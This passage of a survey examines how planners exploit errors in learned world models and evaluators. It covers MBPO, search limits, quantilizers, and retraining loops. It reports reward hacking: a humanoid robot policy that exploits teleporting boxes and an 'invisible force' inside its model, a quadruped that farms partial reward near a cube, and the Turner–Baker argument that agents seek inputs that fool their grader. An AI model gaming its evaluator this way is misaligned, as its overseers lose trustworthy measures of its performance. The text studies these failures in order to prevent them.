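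The set $\Pi_h$ contains every policy that could be optimal at horizon $h$ for some transition probabilities. At a horizon of one step, it contains only the policy that always takes the action with the largest immediate reward (if there are no ties). A longer horizon adds candidates, which gives errors in the model more chances to make a bad policy look best. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model with too many parameters fits the noise in its training data.

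In a test of this prediction on 1,000 random environments with 10 states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, the agent estimated both transitions and rewards from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behavior. The best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, rising with the amount of data. That range gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor. The best horizon was probably this short because random transitions in these environments quickly erase the effect of any one action. In a task where the arm must first move around the cup to grasp it, a three-step planner would fail however good its model was.

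A designer can use the data to choose the horizon. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with a model fitted to two of them, and scored the resulting policy in a model fitted to the third. Choosing the discount factor this way did nearly as well as the best fixed one at every data size. The method works because the estimation errors in separate parts of the data are mostly independent. It would not detect a mistake that affects all the recordings, such as the wrong position labels in the Wall data.

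### The safe horizon

Since a learned world model almost always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also asks how far ahead a planner can look before such an inversion can become large. Call an inversion larger than $\varepsilon$ if the true model prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ points and the learned model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$ points. Let $\delta$ again be the largest share of probability that the world model puts on wrong next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, no inversion larger than $\varepsilon$ exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

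$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The formula follows from the sharp simulation lemma of Lobel and Parr. If two policies have an inversion larger than $\varepsilon$, the world model must be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ about the return of at least one of them. The lemma limits how wrong it can be at effective horizon $h$, and this limit stays at or below $\varepsilon$ exactly when

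$$(h-1)(h-\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

Solving for $h$ gives the safe horizon. For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the condition becomes $(h-1)^2\le100$, so the safe horizon is 11 steps. At $\delta=0.0001$ it is 101 steps, so making the model a hundred times better lengthens the horizon only about ninefold.

This slow growth depends partly on keeping the tolerance at one point. The highest possible return equals the effective horizon, so one point is 9 percent of it at 11 steps but only 1 percent at 101 steps. If the designer instead tolerates inversions of up to 10 percent of the highest return, the same condition gives $H=1+1/(9\delta)$, which grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy:

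| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerating 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerating 10% of the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

An agent with an effective horizon of 333 steps would need an error of at most 9 in a million with the fixed tolerance, or about 1 in 3,000 with the relative one.

These requirements are strict because $\delta$ is a worst case over all states and actions. A world model that is perfect everywhere except in one state, where it is completely wrong, has $\delta=1$ and a safe horizon of $1+\varepsilon$ steps. The measure also counts near misses as complete errors. If a network predicts a single next state and places the cup a millimeter from where it ends up, all of its probability is on the wrong state. The theorem covers only finite environments, but the same measure would have this problem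 in continuous ones too. The theorem also assumes that both models use the same reward function, so it doesn't cover errors from a reward model that overrates some outcomes.

The theorem compares the true and learned models at the same discount factor. A planner within its safe horizon therefore ranks policies almost correctly by their short-term return, but the designer may rank them differently. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study the loss that short-horizon planning causes even when the model is accurate, and identify properties of the rewards and transitions that keep it small.

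### Short rollouts from real states

An agent can imagine only a few steps in its world model and still account for distant rewards if a value function estimates the rewards beyond the last imagined step. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in an algorithm called MBPO. The agent stores every real state it visits. To train its policy, it picks stored states at random, imagines $k$ steps from each with its current policy, and runs a standard actor-critic algorithm on the imagined data. This replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones. A randomly chosen member of an ensemble of models predicts each step.

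They began with a bound on how far the true return can fall below the return of these branched rollouts. Under this bound, the best choice was $k=0$, which means not using the model at all, because the bound assumed that the model gets much worse as soon as the policy changes. They then measured how quickly the model loses accuracy as the policy changes. A model trained on more data made smaller errors on familiar behavior and also lost accuracy more slowly as the policy moved away from it. When they used the measured rate in the bound, short rollouts became worthwhile.

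On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these still produced worse policies than shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what the same actor-critic algorithm achieved without a model after 3 million.

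Janner and colleagues tested directly for exploitation, which would make predicted returns too high. On Hopper, predicted and real returns were highly correlated, and across the other environments the predictions tended to be too low. This is good evidence that an agent can optimize against a learned model without exploiting it much. But it doesn't isolate the effect of short rollouts, because MBPO also uses an ensemble and keeps collecting real data with its latest policy. MBPO did badly on one of the offline tasks of Yu and colleagues, which allowed no new data, so short rollouts alone don't seem to be enough.

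Rollouts can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyzes branched rollouts that have their own discount factor. When that factor is zero, the rollouts never use the dynamics, and the best policy on them just takes the largest immediate reward. MBPO avoids this because its critic estimates the return beyond the rollout, but the critic can be wrong too. In the decomposition of a plan's error, a shorter rollout leaves less room for dynamics errors but gives the value error more weight. Shortening the rollout therefore helps only if the value function is more reliable than the world model, which isn't guaranteed for behavior the agent has never tried.

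The best length also varies from state to state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adjust rollout length to match. This requires a good uncertainty estimate, which a fixed limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Comparing fewer plans

The most direct way to limit the search is to stop it earlier. Tian and colleagues chose a stopping point for CEM using problems separate from the test set, which raised the success rate on Wall from 39 to 56 percent. No other single stopping point would have done better on the test problems, although CEM solved 82 percent of them at one iteration or another. Finding the stopping point required executing plans and checking the results, which takes little effort in a simulator but not when people have to judge each outcome.

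Limiting actions to the recorded range raised success on Wall to 0.52 but lowered overall success on TwoRoom from 0.77 to 0.70, even though it cut the adversarial rate on TwoRoom from 7 to 1 percent. With the limit, the planner hardly ever lost a working plan on TwoRoom, but it found fewer of them. A low adversarial rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a limit helps.

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero with its search tree limited to a depth of one, two, three or five steps, or with no limit. Depth made little difference in most environments, and even in Go and the puzzle game Sokoban a two-step tree gave reasonable results. Unlimited trees helped in those two games, in Ms. Pacman and in the control task Acrobot, but hurt in Minipacman, a simplified maze game. The number of simulations mattered more than depth. More simulations generally produced a stronger policy, but too many made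 it worse in many environments.

Hamrick and colleagues then gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, although most had trained with 50 or fewer. Across environments, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points below that of the standard agent. Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly, Minipacman got worse, and the others showed no overall effect. They suggest that compounding model errors may explain the decline, which is far smaller than the collapse on Wall. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator improved on the standard agent by only about 2 points in the median, so more search could gain little in most of these tasks, even with perfect dynamics.

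The decline was sharper in mazes that the Minipacman agents had not seen in training. With the learned model, performance improved slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell steeply. With the exact simulator, it did not begin to fall until 3,125 simulations. Only the value function and policy network were learned in that case, so their errors alone can reduce performance when the search is long enough.

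Even a small search can hurt performance. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at each level instead of following the policy network's suggestions. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even with exact dynamics. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five possible moves once, and an agent that then took the move with the highest value did much worse than the policy network alone. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value function is least accurate for moves the agent rarely makes. Which plans the planner considers can therefore matter more than how many it considers.

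### What replanning fixes and what it hides

Tian and colleagues found that CEM solved 88 percent of the Wall problems with replanning and 39 percent with a single full search. Part of this gain comes from early stopping, because the standard Wall test ends each search after 10 iterations. The first plan in this test solved 54 percent of the problems, and a second plan, made from where the first left the agent, solved about three quarters of the rest.

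Replanning works because the new search starts from a real observation. The prediction errors that built up over the first plan are gone, and the agent may be closer to the goal. But a success rate measured with replanning is a poor measure of how often single plans succeed. The test counts an episode as solved if the agent eventually reaches the goal, so a bad plan followed by a good one counts the same as a good plan. If half of all plans fail and each attempt is independent, an agent with five attempts still succeeds 97 percent of the time.

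On the Wall task, a failed plan leaves the agent on the wrong side of a wall, but it can walk back. If a robot arm breaks a cup, the next plan can't repair it. Replanning therefore reduces the harm from model exploitation when mistakes are reversible. When they aren't, the single-plan failure rate is more relevant.

Replanning can even make exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues point out that planners commonly start each new search from the previous solution, so the plan goes through many more rounds of optimization than in a single search. In Half-cheetah, their gradient planner failed completely with replanning because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states.

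### Staying close to recorded behavior

Boney and colleagues proposed a limit that applies to the plans themselves, so the planner can search as long as it likes but pays for unusual plans. They train a *denoising autoencoder*, a network that receives a short window of recorded observations and actions with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. The network hardly changes a familiar window but pulls an unfamiliar one toward something it has seen. The planner then maximizes

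$$G-\alpha\sum_{\tau}\lVert g(x_\tau)-x_\tau\rVert^2$$

Here $G$ is the predicted return, $x_\tau$ is a window of the imagined rollout, $g$ is the denoiser, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has a statistical justification, because the best possible denoiser moves a noisy point by an amount proportional to the gradient of the log-probability, so its correction points toward familiar plans. A KL penalty toward a reference policy discourages unfamiliar actions, while this penalty also discourages unfamiliar states.

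In their reactor example, the world model learned from about half a million simulated steps under conventional controllers, and the planner improved a fixed 30-hour plan in 10,000 gradient steps. Without the penalty, this produced the plan that broke the pressure limit. (The limit is probably the 3,000 kPa given in the paper's appendix, not the 300 kPa in its main text, because the target pressure was 2,850 kPa.) With the penalty, the real reactor stayed close to the prediction and reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under the controllers engineers had designed for it.

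For Half-cheetah, they took world models trained for 300 episodes and replanned at every step:

| Planner | Average return without penalty | Average return with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Gradient planner | Failed | 12,796 |

Returns varied by about 3,000 points, and the averages cover only three models and five episodes, so CEM's improvement is uncertain. It is much clearer that limiting the search kept the gradient planner from failing.

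The penalty had a drawback when the agent had to learn from scratch. The agent found a good running gait within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten, and even with longer training it never caught up with the unpenalized method. Boney and colleagues think that the penalty discouraged exploration, since an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar doesn't collect data about it.

They also argue that the planner won't exploit the denoiser's own errors, because the denoiser learns the gradient of the log-probability directly. Their experiments are consistent with this, but the argument doesn't hold in every case. Suppose half of the recordings show the arm passing an obstacle on the left and half show it passing on the right. A plan that goes through the middle is equally far from both groups, so the pulls toward them cancel and even a perfect denoiser leaves the plan unchanged.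 The penalty is then close to zero, even though the plan hits the obstacle and resembles none of the recordings.

Later work applies similar ideas to latent world models. In 2025, Eric Jing and Abdeslam Boularias introduced a novelty detector that scores a plan by its predicted trajectory, but such scores barely separated failing plans from working ones on Wall and Cube. ACID instead checks whether the planned actions match the predicted states. Tian and colleagues report that ACID brought gains on four world models, and they refine it with a round-trip check. The denoising autoencoder probably works partly because it makes the same comparison, since each of its windows contains both actions and observations.

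### Choosing at random among good plans

All of these planners still return the best-scoring plan they can find under their limits. A *quantilizer* doesn't follow that rule. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), credits the idea to its researcher Jessica Taylor. The motivating example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

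A quantilizer needs a number $q$ between 0 and 1 and a *base distribution*, which gives each plan a probability before any optimization, such as the probability that a person would choose it. It ranks the plans by predicted score, keeps the best-scoring ones that have total base probability $q$, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their base probabilities. In practice, an agent can draw 10,000 plans from the base distribution, keep the 100 with the highest predicted scores, and pick one of those uniformly at random, which corresponds to $q=0.01$.

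No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. It follows that for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

With $q=0.01$, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution is a person's plans, and one in a million of them would cause a disaster, then at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's plans would. The designer doesn't need to know how harmful each plan is, and the bound holds however wrong the evaluator is, even if it ranks all the disasters at the top.

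The example with the harmful glitch, which affects one plan in 1,000, shows how this differs from maximizing. A quantilizer that uses random plans as its base distribution gets the following results:

| Fraction q | Chance of choosing a glitched plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.03 | 3% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5.0 |

At $q=0.01$, the quantilizer's average true value is 1.2, however many plans the agent draws. A search over 100 plans averaged 1.1, and a search over 10,000 fell to −3.9. The quantilizer also does far better than the KL-penalized policy, which gained at most a few hundredths of a point at the penalty strengths that kept the glitch contained. A KL penalty lets an extremely high score compensate for a low prior probability, whereas a quantilizer treats a score of 20 the same as one just above the cutoff. But $q$ has to be well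 above the frequency of glitched plans, which a designer usually doesn't know.

The same kind of bound holds for best-of-$n$ sampling, with $n$ in place of $1/q$. It doesn't hold for CEM, because after 30 rounds CEM can converge on plans that its first distribution would almost never have produced.

The main objection is that a quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. If one base plan in 1,000 is disastrous, $q=0.01$ allows a disaster in one case out of ten. Random joint commands would be a poor base distribution for a robot, because random flailing already breaks things. Imitating people is more promising, but the bound is then relative to the learned imitation, which can do things that no person would. Long tasks are also a problem if the agent quantilizes each action separately. With 12 actions and $q=0.01$, a particular sequence can become up to $100^{12}$, or $10^{24}$,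 times as likely, so the bound no longer usefully limits the risk. The agent has to quantilize whole plans instead, which requires a base distribution over them.

### The price in ability

The cap on the probability of bad outcomes also applies to good ones. Suppose a person would find a working plan for a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ finds it at most once in 1,000 attempts. To find it reliably, the agent needs $q$ to be about 0.00001, but at that setting an equally rare disastrous plan can also become almost certain. The outcome then depends on which plan the evaluator ranks higher, so the agent relies on the evaluator as much as an ordinary planner does.

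The other limits have roughly the same drawback. They reduce performance only slightly when ordinary behavior is already close to the best available, as in most of the environments that Hamrick and colleagues tested, where shallow trees did about as well as deep ones. They reduce it more in Go, where deeper search still improves play, and most when the purpose of the search is to find a plan that nobody has tried.

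## Does retraining on the planner's mistakes remove them?

When an overrated plan fails, the agent gets a recording of what the plan really does. It can add the recording to its training data, retrain its models and search again. This remedy needs neither an uncertainty estimate nor a limit on the search, but the agent has to make the mistake first.

### How the correction loop works

The loop has four steps:

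1. Search for the plan with the highest predicted score and execute it.
2. Record the real states and rewards, including the point where they depart from the prediction.
3. Retrain the world model and the evaluator on the old and new recordings.
4. Search again with the retrained networks.

In a simple case, one can prove that this works. Let the number of plans be finite and the environment deterministic, and let each execution correct the score of the executed plan and no other. No plan can then disappoint the planner twice, so at some point the loop settles on a plan $a$ whose predicted score is right. For any other plan $b$ that the model doesn't underrate,

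$$J(b)\;\le\;\hat J(b)\;\le\;\hat J(a)=J(a)$$

so $a$ is at least as good as $b$. The condition about underrating matters. The planner seeks out overrated plans, so it executes and corrects them, but it may never try an underrated plan. The loop is therefore well suited to model exploitation and less suited to finding good plans that the model wrongly dismisses.

The number of failures the loop needs depends on how well the network generalizes from each one. In the fast-arm example, the planner chose a speed of 3 and got a return of −3 instead of 6. A retrained model that fits a parabola through its old data and this result recovers the true curve, and the next search picks the best speed. If the model instead has unrelated errors on one plan in 1,000, a fixed set of 10,000 plans contains about ten errors, and the loop has to correct them one failure at a time. If the planner draws new plans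 from a much larger space every time, ten corrections make almost no difference.

MuZero and the first three versions of Dreamer run this loop throughout training. Their models only have to be accurate near the behavior that the agent currently prefers, which is where He and colleagues found MuZero's predictions most accurate. The new data follow that behavior as it changes. *Rollback* (2026), a method for training policies in a world model, also keeps updating the model, because an improving policy drifts toward the states that the model's training data cover least. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes a similar loop for robots and traces it to Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1991 algorithm.

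Retraining on mistakes works only if the agent can notice them, make many of them without serious harm, and undo them. An agent can do all three in games, but a robot in a kitchen may not notice that it has cracked a cup, can't fail thousands of times without serious harm, and can't undo a fire.

### Patching a humanoid robot's world model

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* provides the clearest demonstration on a real robot. A Unitree G1 humanoid had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter world model on 16.5 hours of unstructured robot recordings, then trained a policy entirely inside that model, without having it imitate people.

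The policy found ways to get reward that worked only in the model. In one imagined rollout, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box toward itself by what the team calls an "invisible force". The team ran these policies on the real robot, where the tricks presumably failed, and fine-tuned the model on the recordings. They did this seven times, adding between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data per round and 4.4 hours in total. In the rollouts they show from the fine-tuned model, both tricks no longer work.

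The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real trials, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations, so the loop produced a competent policy but not a clearly better one. Without a real-robot result for a policy trained in the unpatched model, we can't tell how much of the success came from patching. Human operators also helped find the errors by exploring the model with a virtual-reality headset and looking for regions that it predicted badly.

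The same project includes an exploit that a more accurate dynamics model would probably not have fixed. A four-legged robot had to push a cube into a soccer goal, and the reward model gave 1 for frames that resembled the task and 10 for frames with the cube at the goal. When the team trained a policy with PPO on short episodes, it learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly to collect rewards of 1. Doubling the episode length produced a policy they could test on the robot, and it got the cube into the goal in 4 of 10 trials.

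### Retraining on planned and on perturbed trajectories

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested the loop more systematically in simulation, using DINO-WM with a gradient-based planner. On the PointMaze task, this planner reduced the predicted distance to the goal while the real distance hardly fell. CEM showed almost no such gap, which agrees with the adversarial rate of zero that Tian and colleagues measured for CEM on the same task.

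Agrawal and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning the model. *Online world modeling* is the correction loop: the planner proposes actions, a simulator executes them, and the model trains on the real outcome. *Adversarial world modeling* executes nothing. It takes a recorded latent state $z$, action $a$ and next state $z'$, and changes the inputs slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error. The model then learns to predict the recorded next state anyway:

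$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\lVert f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\,a+\delta_a)-z'\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the world model, and each entry of the perturbations $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ has to stay within a small fixed range. Success rates on 50 problems per task, with replanning, were:

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
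|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Retraining on the planner's own trajectories helped on only one of three tasks and did not narrow the gap between predicted and real distance. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't make gradient planning work. The result is evidence against assuming that retraining will remove the planner's mistakes, but the fine-tuning was fairly limited: a single epoch on 500 to 6,000 planned trajectories, depending on the task.

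Adversarial training worked much better, although it adds no information about the environment. Its training targets are also slightly wrong, because a slightly different action leads to a slightly different state. But it makes the model's predictions change less abruptly when the inputs change, so a gradient planner has fewer misleading gradients to follow. It can't teach the model about a wall that never appears in its recordings, and large perturbations of the latent state made planning worse. The test allowed ten rounds of replanning, so the success rates don't show how often a single plan still fails.

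### When the recordings themselves are wrong

The loop also depends on the new recordings being correct. On Wall, where the released data contain wrong positions, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned DINO-WM on corrected labels. CEM's success rate without replanning rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and its adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 percent. On a subset of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached a success rate of only 0.42 with the original labels, compared with 0.84 with the corrected ones.

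So most of the exploitation on this task came from one error, and fixing its cause removed nearly all of the exploitation. But the researchers had to find that cause themselves. An agent that kept recording its positions in the same faulty way could have repeated the loop many times and relearned the mistake each time. This may be part of why online training didn't improve results on Wall, if the new trajectories were labeled in the same way.

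### Searching for errors on purpose

A designer can also look for the model's errors before a planner runs into them. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) trains a second policy to play Minecraft, and its reward is the world model's error in predicting what its actions will do. The world model then trains on an even mix of these failures and ordinary human play.

A penalty keeps the searching policy close to one that imitates people. With a weak penalty, the policy learned to whip the camera around, which is hard to predict but gives the model little useful training data. With stronger penalties, it found errors in more ordinary play. Güzel and colleagues report that fine-tuning on this play produced better predictions than the same amount of fine-tuning on the imitating policy's own play. They measured prediction error but not whether a planner could still exploit the model.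 The penalty also makes the search less thorough, because it keeps the policy away from situations that a planner without the penalty may reach.

### Repairing the dynamics from human comparisons

All of these methods need real outcomes, whether new or recorded. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose to ask people instead. A person sees two imagined rollouts and says which is more physically realistic. The world model should then assign that rollout $\sigma^0$ a higher probability than the other rollout $\sigma^1$:

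$$P(\sigma^0\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}},\qquad \ell(\sigma)=\sum_t\log \hat{\mathcal T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

People usually use this formula to fit a reward model to human preferences. Here the log-probability $\ell$ under the learned dynamics $\hat{\mathcal T}$ replaces the reward, so the labels correct the dynamics directly. The wording of the question matters a lot. If one imagined route through a maze reaches the goal sooner by passing through a wall, a person asked which route is *better* may choose it and reinforce the exploit. Asking which route is more *realistic* avoids this, because the person will reject the one that passes through the wall.

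RENEW picks most of its questions where an ensemble of world models disagrees. In one experiment, Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models on 500 moves in small mazes and then fine-tuned them on 1,600 comparisons. They report the share of moves that the model predicts correctly:

| Maze size | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
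| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

These results are preliminary. A program that knew the true dynamics supplied the labels, and the experiment measured the repaired models' accuracy but did not run a planner on them. In a maze with 400 possible moves, a model that is 97.2 percent accurate still gets about 11 wrong, and one error that lets the planner move through a wall can be enough to create a shortcut. Comparisons also carry little information. When learning dynamics from scratch, the method needed about a million comparisons to match training on 1,000 recorded moves. On the puzzle game Sokoban, 100,000 randomly chosen comparisons made the pretrained model worse, while the same number chosen by RENEW improved it.

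The larger limitation is that people can only reject what looks wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target gross violations, such as objects that vanish or pass through walls. A person could have caught the teleporting box, but the error on Wall, where the agent moves half as far as it should, looks natural, and so does a predicted grasp that would miss in reality.

### Defenses against an outside attacker

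*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) tests training defenses, but against a different threat from the planner's own search. In the paper, an attacker makes small changes to the camera image, so that the encoder mistakes the present state for another one or the world model predicts the wrong effect for each action. When a planner searches, the image is genuine and only the actions vary, so the errors it finds are in the predictions that follow.

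This difference determines which defense works. Rathbun and colleagues prove that if the encoder maps images of two different states to the same latent state, no predictor can always be right about what happens next. In their experiments, adversarial training of the predictor gave little or no protection and lowered success on clean images. Training the encoder to ignore small changes worked well. In one test, the attack made a Dreamer-like model rank the wrong action sequence first in 63 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the task, and the encoder trained this way reduced this to between 7 and 15 percent.

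One of the models they successfully attacked was a DINO-WM with Agrawal and colleagues' adversarially trained predictor, so the training that helped a gradient planner did not stop an attacker. Conversely, a robust encoder probably does little to stop a planner from exploiting the predictor's errors about unusual actions, because it doesn't correct them.

### Does each round leave errors for the next search?

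The value-inversion theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies to a retrained model. Unless retraining makes the model perfect, some reversals will almost always remain, though they may be too small to matter.

In the glitch example, 63 percent of searches over 1,000 plans included a glitched plan. If retraining removes nine tenths of the glitches, that figure falls to about 10 percent, but searching over 10,000 plans raises it back to 63 percent. Retraining therefore has to remove more glitches as the search gets stronger, and a designer who retrains and then switches to a stronger planner may find glitched plans in as many searches as before.

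Retraining can also bring old errors back, since a network that learns new examples may get worse on earlier ones. In every round, the humanoid team fine-tuned on all the data collected so far, which reduces this risk. Güzel and colleagues rescore their stored failures after each update, so a failure keeps its priority if the model stops improving or gets worse on it.

No one seems to have measured the adversarial rate after every round of retraining, which a direct answer would require. The humanoid experiment comes closest, with seven rounds, but it reports how much data each round added, not how often the policy still exploited the model. The amounts rose until the fifth round and then fell, but this is weak evidence about exploitation because the team decided how much to record. On Wall, correcting the labels reduced the adversarial rate in one step, with a fixed planner and a known cause.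 It is still unknown whether the rate keeps falling when the causes are many and unidentified.

### When the first mistake can't be undone

The most serious objection to the loop is that it learns from a harmful plan only after the plan has caused harm. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. This was a modeling failure and not clearly a case of a planner exploiting its model, but data from it can only improve later versions of the car, after the pedestrian has been hurt. They also point out that recordings of near-failures in driving would be especially useful for training but are dangerous to collect.

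The natural reply is to make the mistakes somewhere safe first, in a simulator or at a small scale. The humanoid team did something like this. Their policy could move each joint by at most 0.02 radians per step, or about 11 degrees per second, so it was unlikely to hurt anyone when it tried and failed to pull the box with an invisible force. For tasks like this one, that seems to be enough.

Retraining is a weaker remedy in other settings. Agrawal and colleagues note that realistic tasks usually lack the simulator that online training needs. Where a simulator exists, it is another imperfect model, and a designer who keeps searching until a plan passes is optimizing against it too. If the simulator wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 100, a planner that proposes 100 dangerous plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

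Small-scale tests miss failures that occur only at large scale. A trading agent with a thousand dollars can't crash a market, so testing it doesn't show whether the same strategy would crash one with a hundred billion. Detecting rare failures also takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 fails, a designer needs about 3,000 executions without a failure, and has to start counting again whenever retraining changes the model or the planner becomes stronger.

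## Can a capable agent plan without optimizing against its own evaluator?

Pessimism, limits on search and retraining are meant to make the score or the search safer, but the agent still looks for the highest-scoring plan. In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that this design is itself the mistake. An agent built to maximize the output of a *grader*, their word for whatever evaluates plans, will look for inputs that fool the grader, and they doubt that any patch can reliably prevent this. They also think the problem is specific to this design and that an agent can plan well without it.

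### Wanting to work hard or wanting a good evaluation

Turner and Baker imagine a mother who can choose what her son will care about. He has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him want to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or she could make him want to work hard and behave well. They call the boy evaluation-child in the first case and value-child in the second.

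At first the two boys act alike, because the easiest way to get a good evaluation is to work. But evaluation-child gets better at predicting his mother's judgments, including her mistakes. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans that involve him a little higher, so the boy studies less and spends more time near the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that a meaningless pattern of chalk marks makes his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to draw the chalk marks, because drawing them isn't hard work.

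Both boys evaluate plans, but for different purposes. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun uses an evaluation. He would be a *grader-optimizer* if his only goal were to find the plan with the highest fun rating. He would then want anything that raised the rating, whether or not the day turned out to be fun.

Turner also describes how value-child might plan. Before class, the boy's friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that this will distract him in math, works out what is causing the prediction, and walks off to ask someone about a homework problem. He plans without comparing all possible mornings to find the top-rated one.

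Turner says the argument doesn't apply to a grader that only gives rewards during training, because those rewards shape the agent without necessarily becoming its goal. He also says it has little force when the agent has only a few possible actions, or when the grader just approves a short list of plans that the designer wrote. It applies when the agent is supposed to find a good plan that the designer couldn't have specified. There, he thinks "pick five flowers" fails in the same way as "do what people value", because the search exploits errors in the grader however simple the goal is. He personally estimated a probability of about 95 percent that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally capable agent, and about 90 percent even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent.

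Value-child is also safe partly because he compares only a few plans, which would reduce the risk whatever he wanted. In the earlier glitch example, a set of five plans includes a glitch only about 0.5 percent of the time, so a grader-optimizer that could compare only five ordinary plans would be nearly as safe. The boys' motives matter more once they can choose how many plans to consider and where to look for them.

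### Does a planner need a reason to look for loopholes?

A long online debate about the same problem began when someone asked where the adversary comes from if no outsider is attacking the agent. One participant replied that the adversary is the agent's own planner, and described the MuZero-like agent from the original argument. Another objected that a capable agent would have no reason to use its planner that way.

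They discussed an agent trained to make diamonds, whose value function also gives full marks to "liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make. The objector pointed out that in training the agent was rewarded only for real diamonds, which strengthened thoughts such as studying geology or improving a method of synthesis. Nothing strengthened the thought of finding a fake that the value function scores as a diamond. On this view, the agent uses its planner for ordinary tasks such as finding a route, not to maximize the value function's output. A *reflective* agent, which also chooses what to think about, could predict that searching for the plan its value function rates highest would produce few diamonds, and so wouldn't run that search.

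The defender replied that the agent doesn't need a reason. If it compares many plans and ranks them by predicted value, plans to make liemonds will rank highest because it can make more of them. A capable agent will also think of plans unlike any in its training. Someone who wants to save lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can simulate them later, although nothing in human evolution rewarded this. Similarly, an agent that can think of opening a print shop to make money can probably also think of counterfeiting it.

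They did agree about one design, an agent that samples a whole future $h$ with probability

$$P(h)=\frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'}e^{U(h')/T}}$$

where $U$ is the predicted score and $T$ is a small number. This is the KL-penalized optimum from language-model training, with a reference policy that treats all futures as equally likely. The objector accepted that this agent needs an evaluator without exploitable errors, but called it a poor way to plan, since a sensible agent never considers most possible futures. The defender's answer was that leaving out plans to save computation doesn't specifically leave out the overrated ones. This is a fair point, although a generator trained on plans that worked will probably leave out many of them.

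They also disagreed about whether a habit of trying tricks would survive training. In the defender's sketch, the action network finds an error in the value function every 100 training steps and exploits it for 50 steps, until human labels correct it. The correction removes the error but doesn't penalize the habit, so the habit may survive until the next error. The objector expected the habit to fade because making diamonds earns reward all the time. Neither tested this, and the outcome probably depends on how large the false rewards are. Both thought it dangerous to keep training the planner on tasks whose outcomes nobody can label, because the planner would keep adapting to an uncorrected value function.

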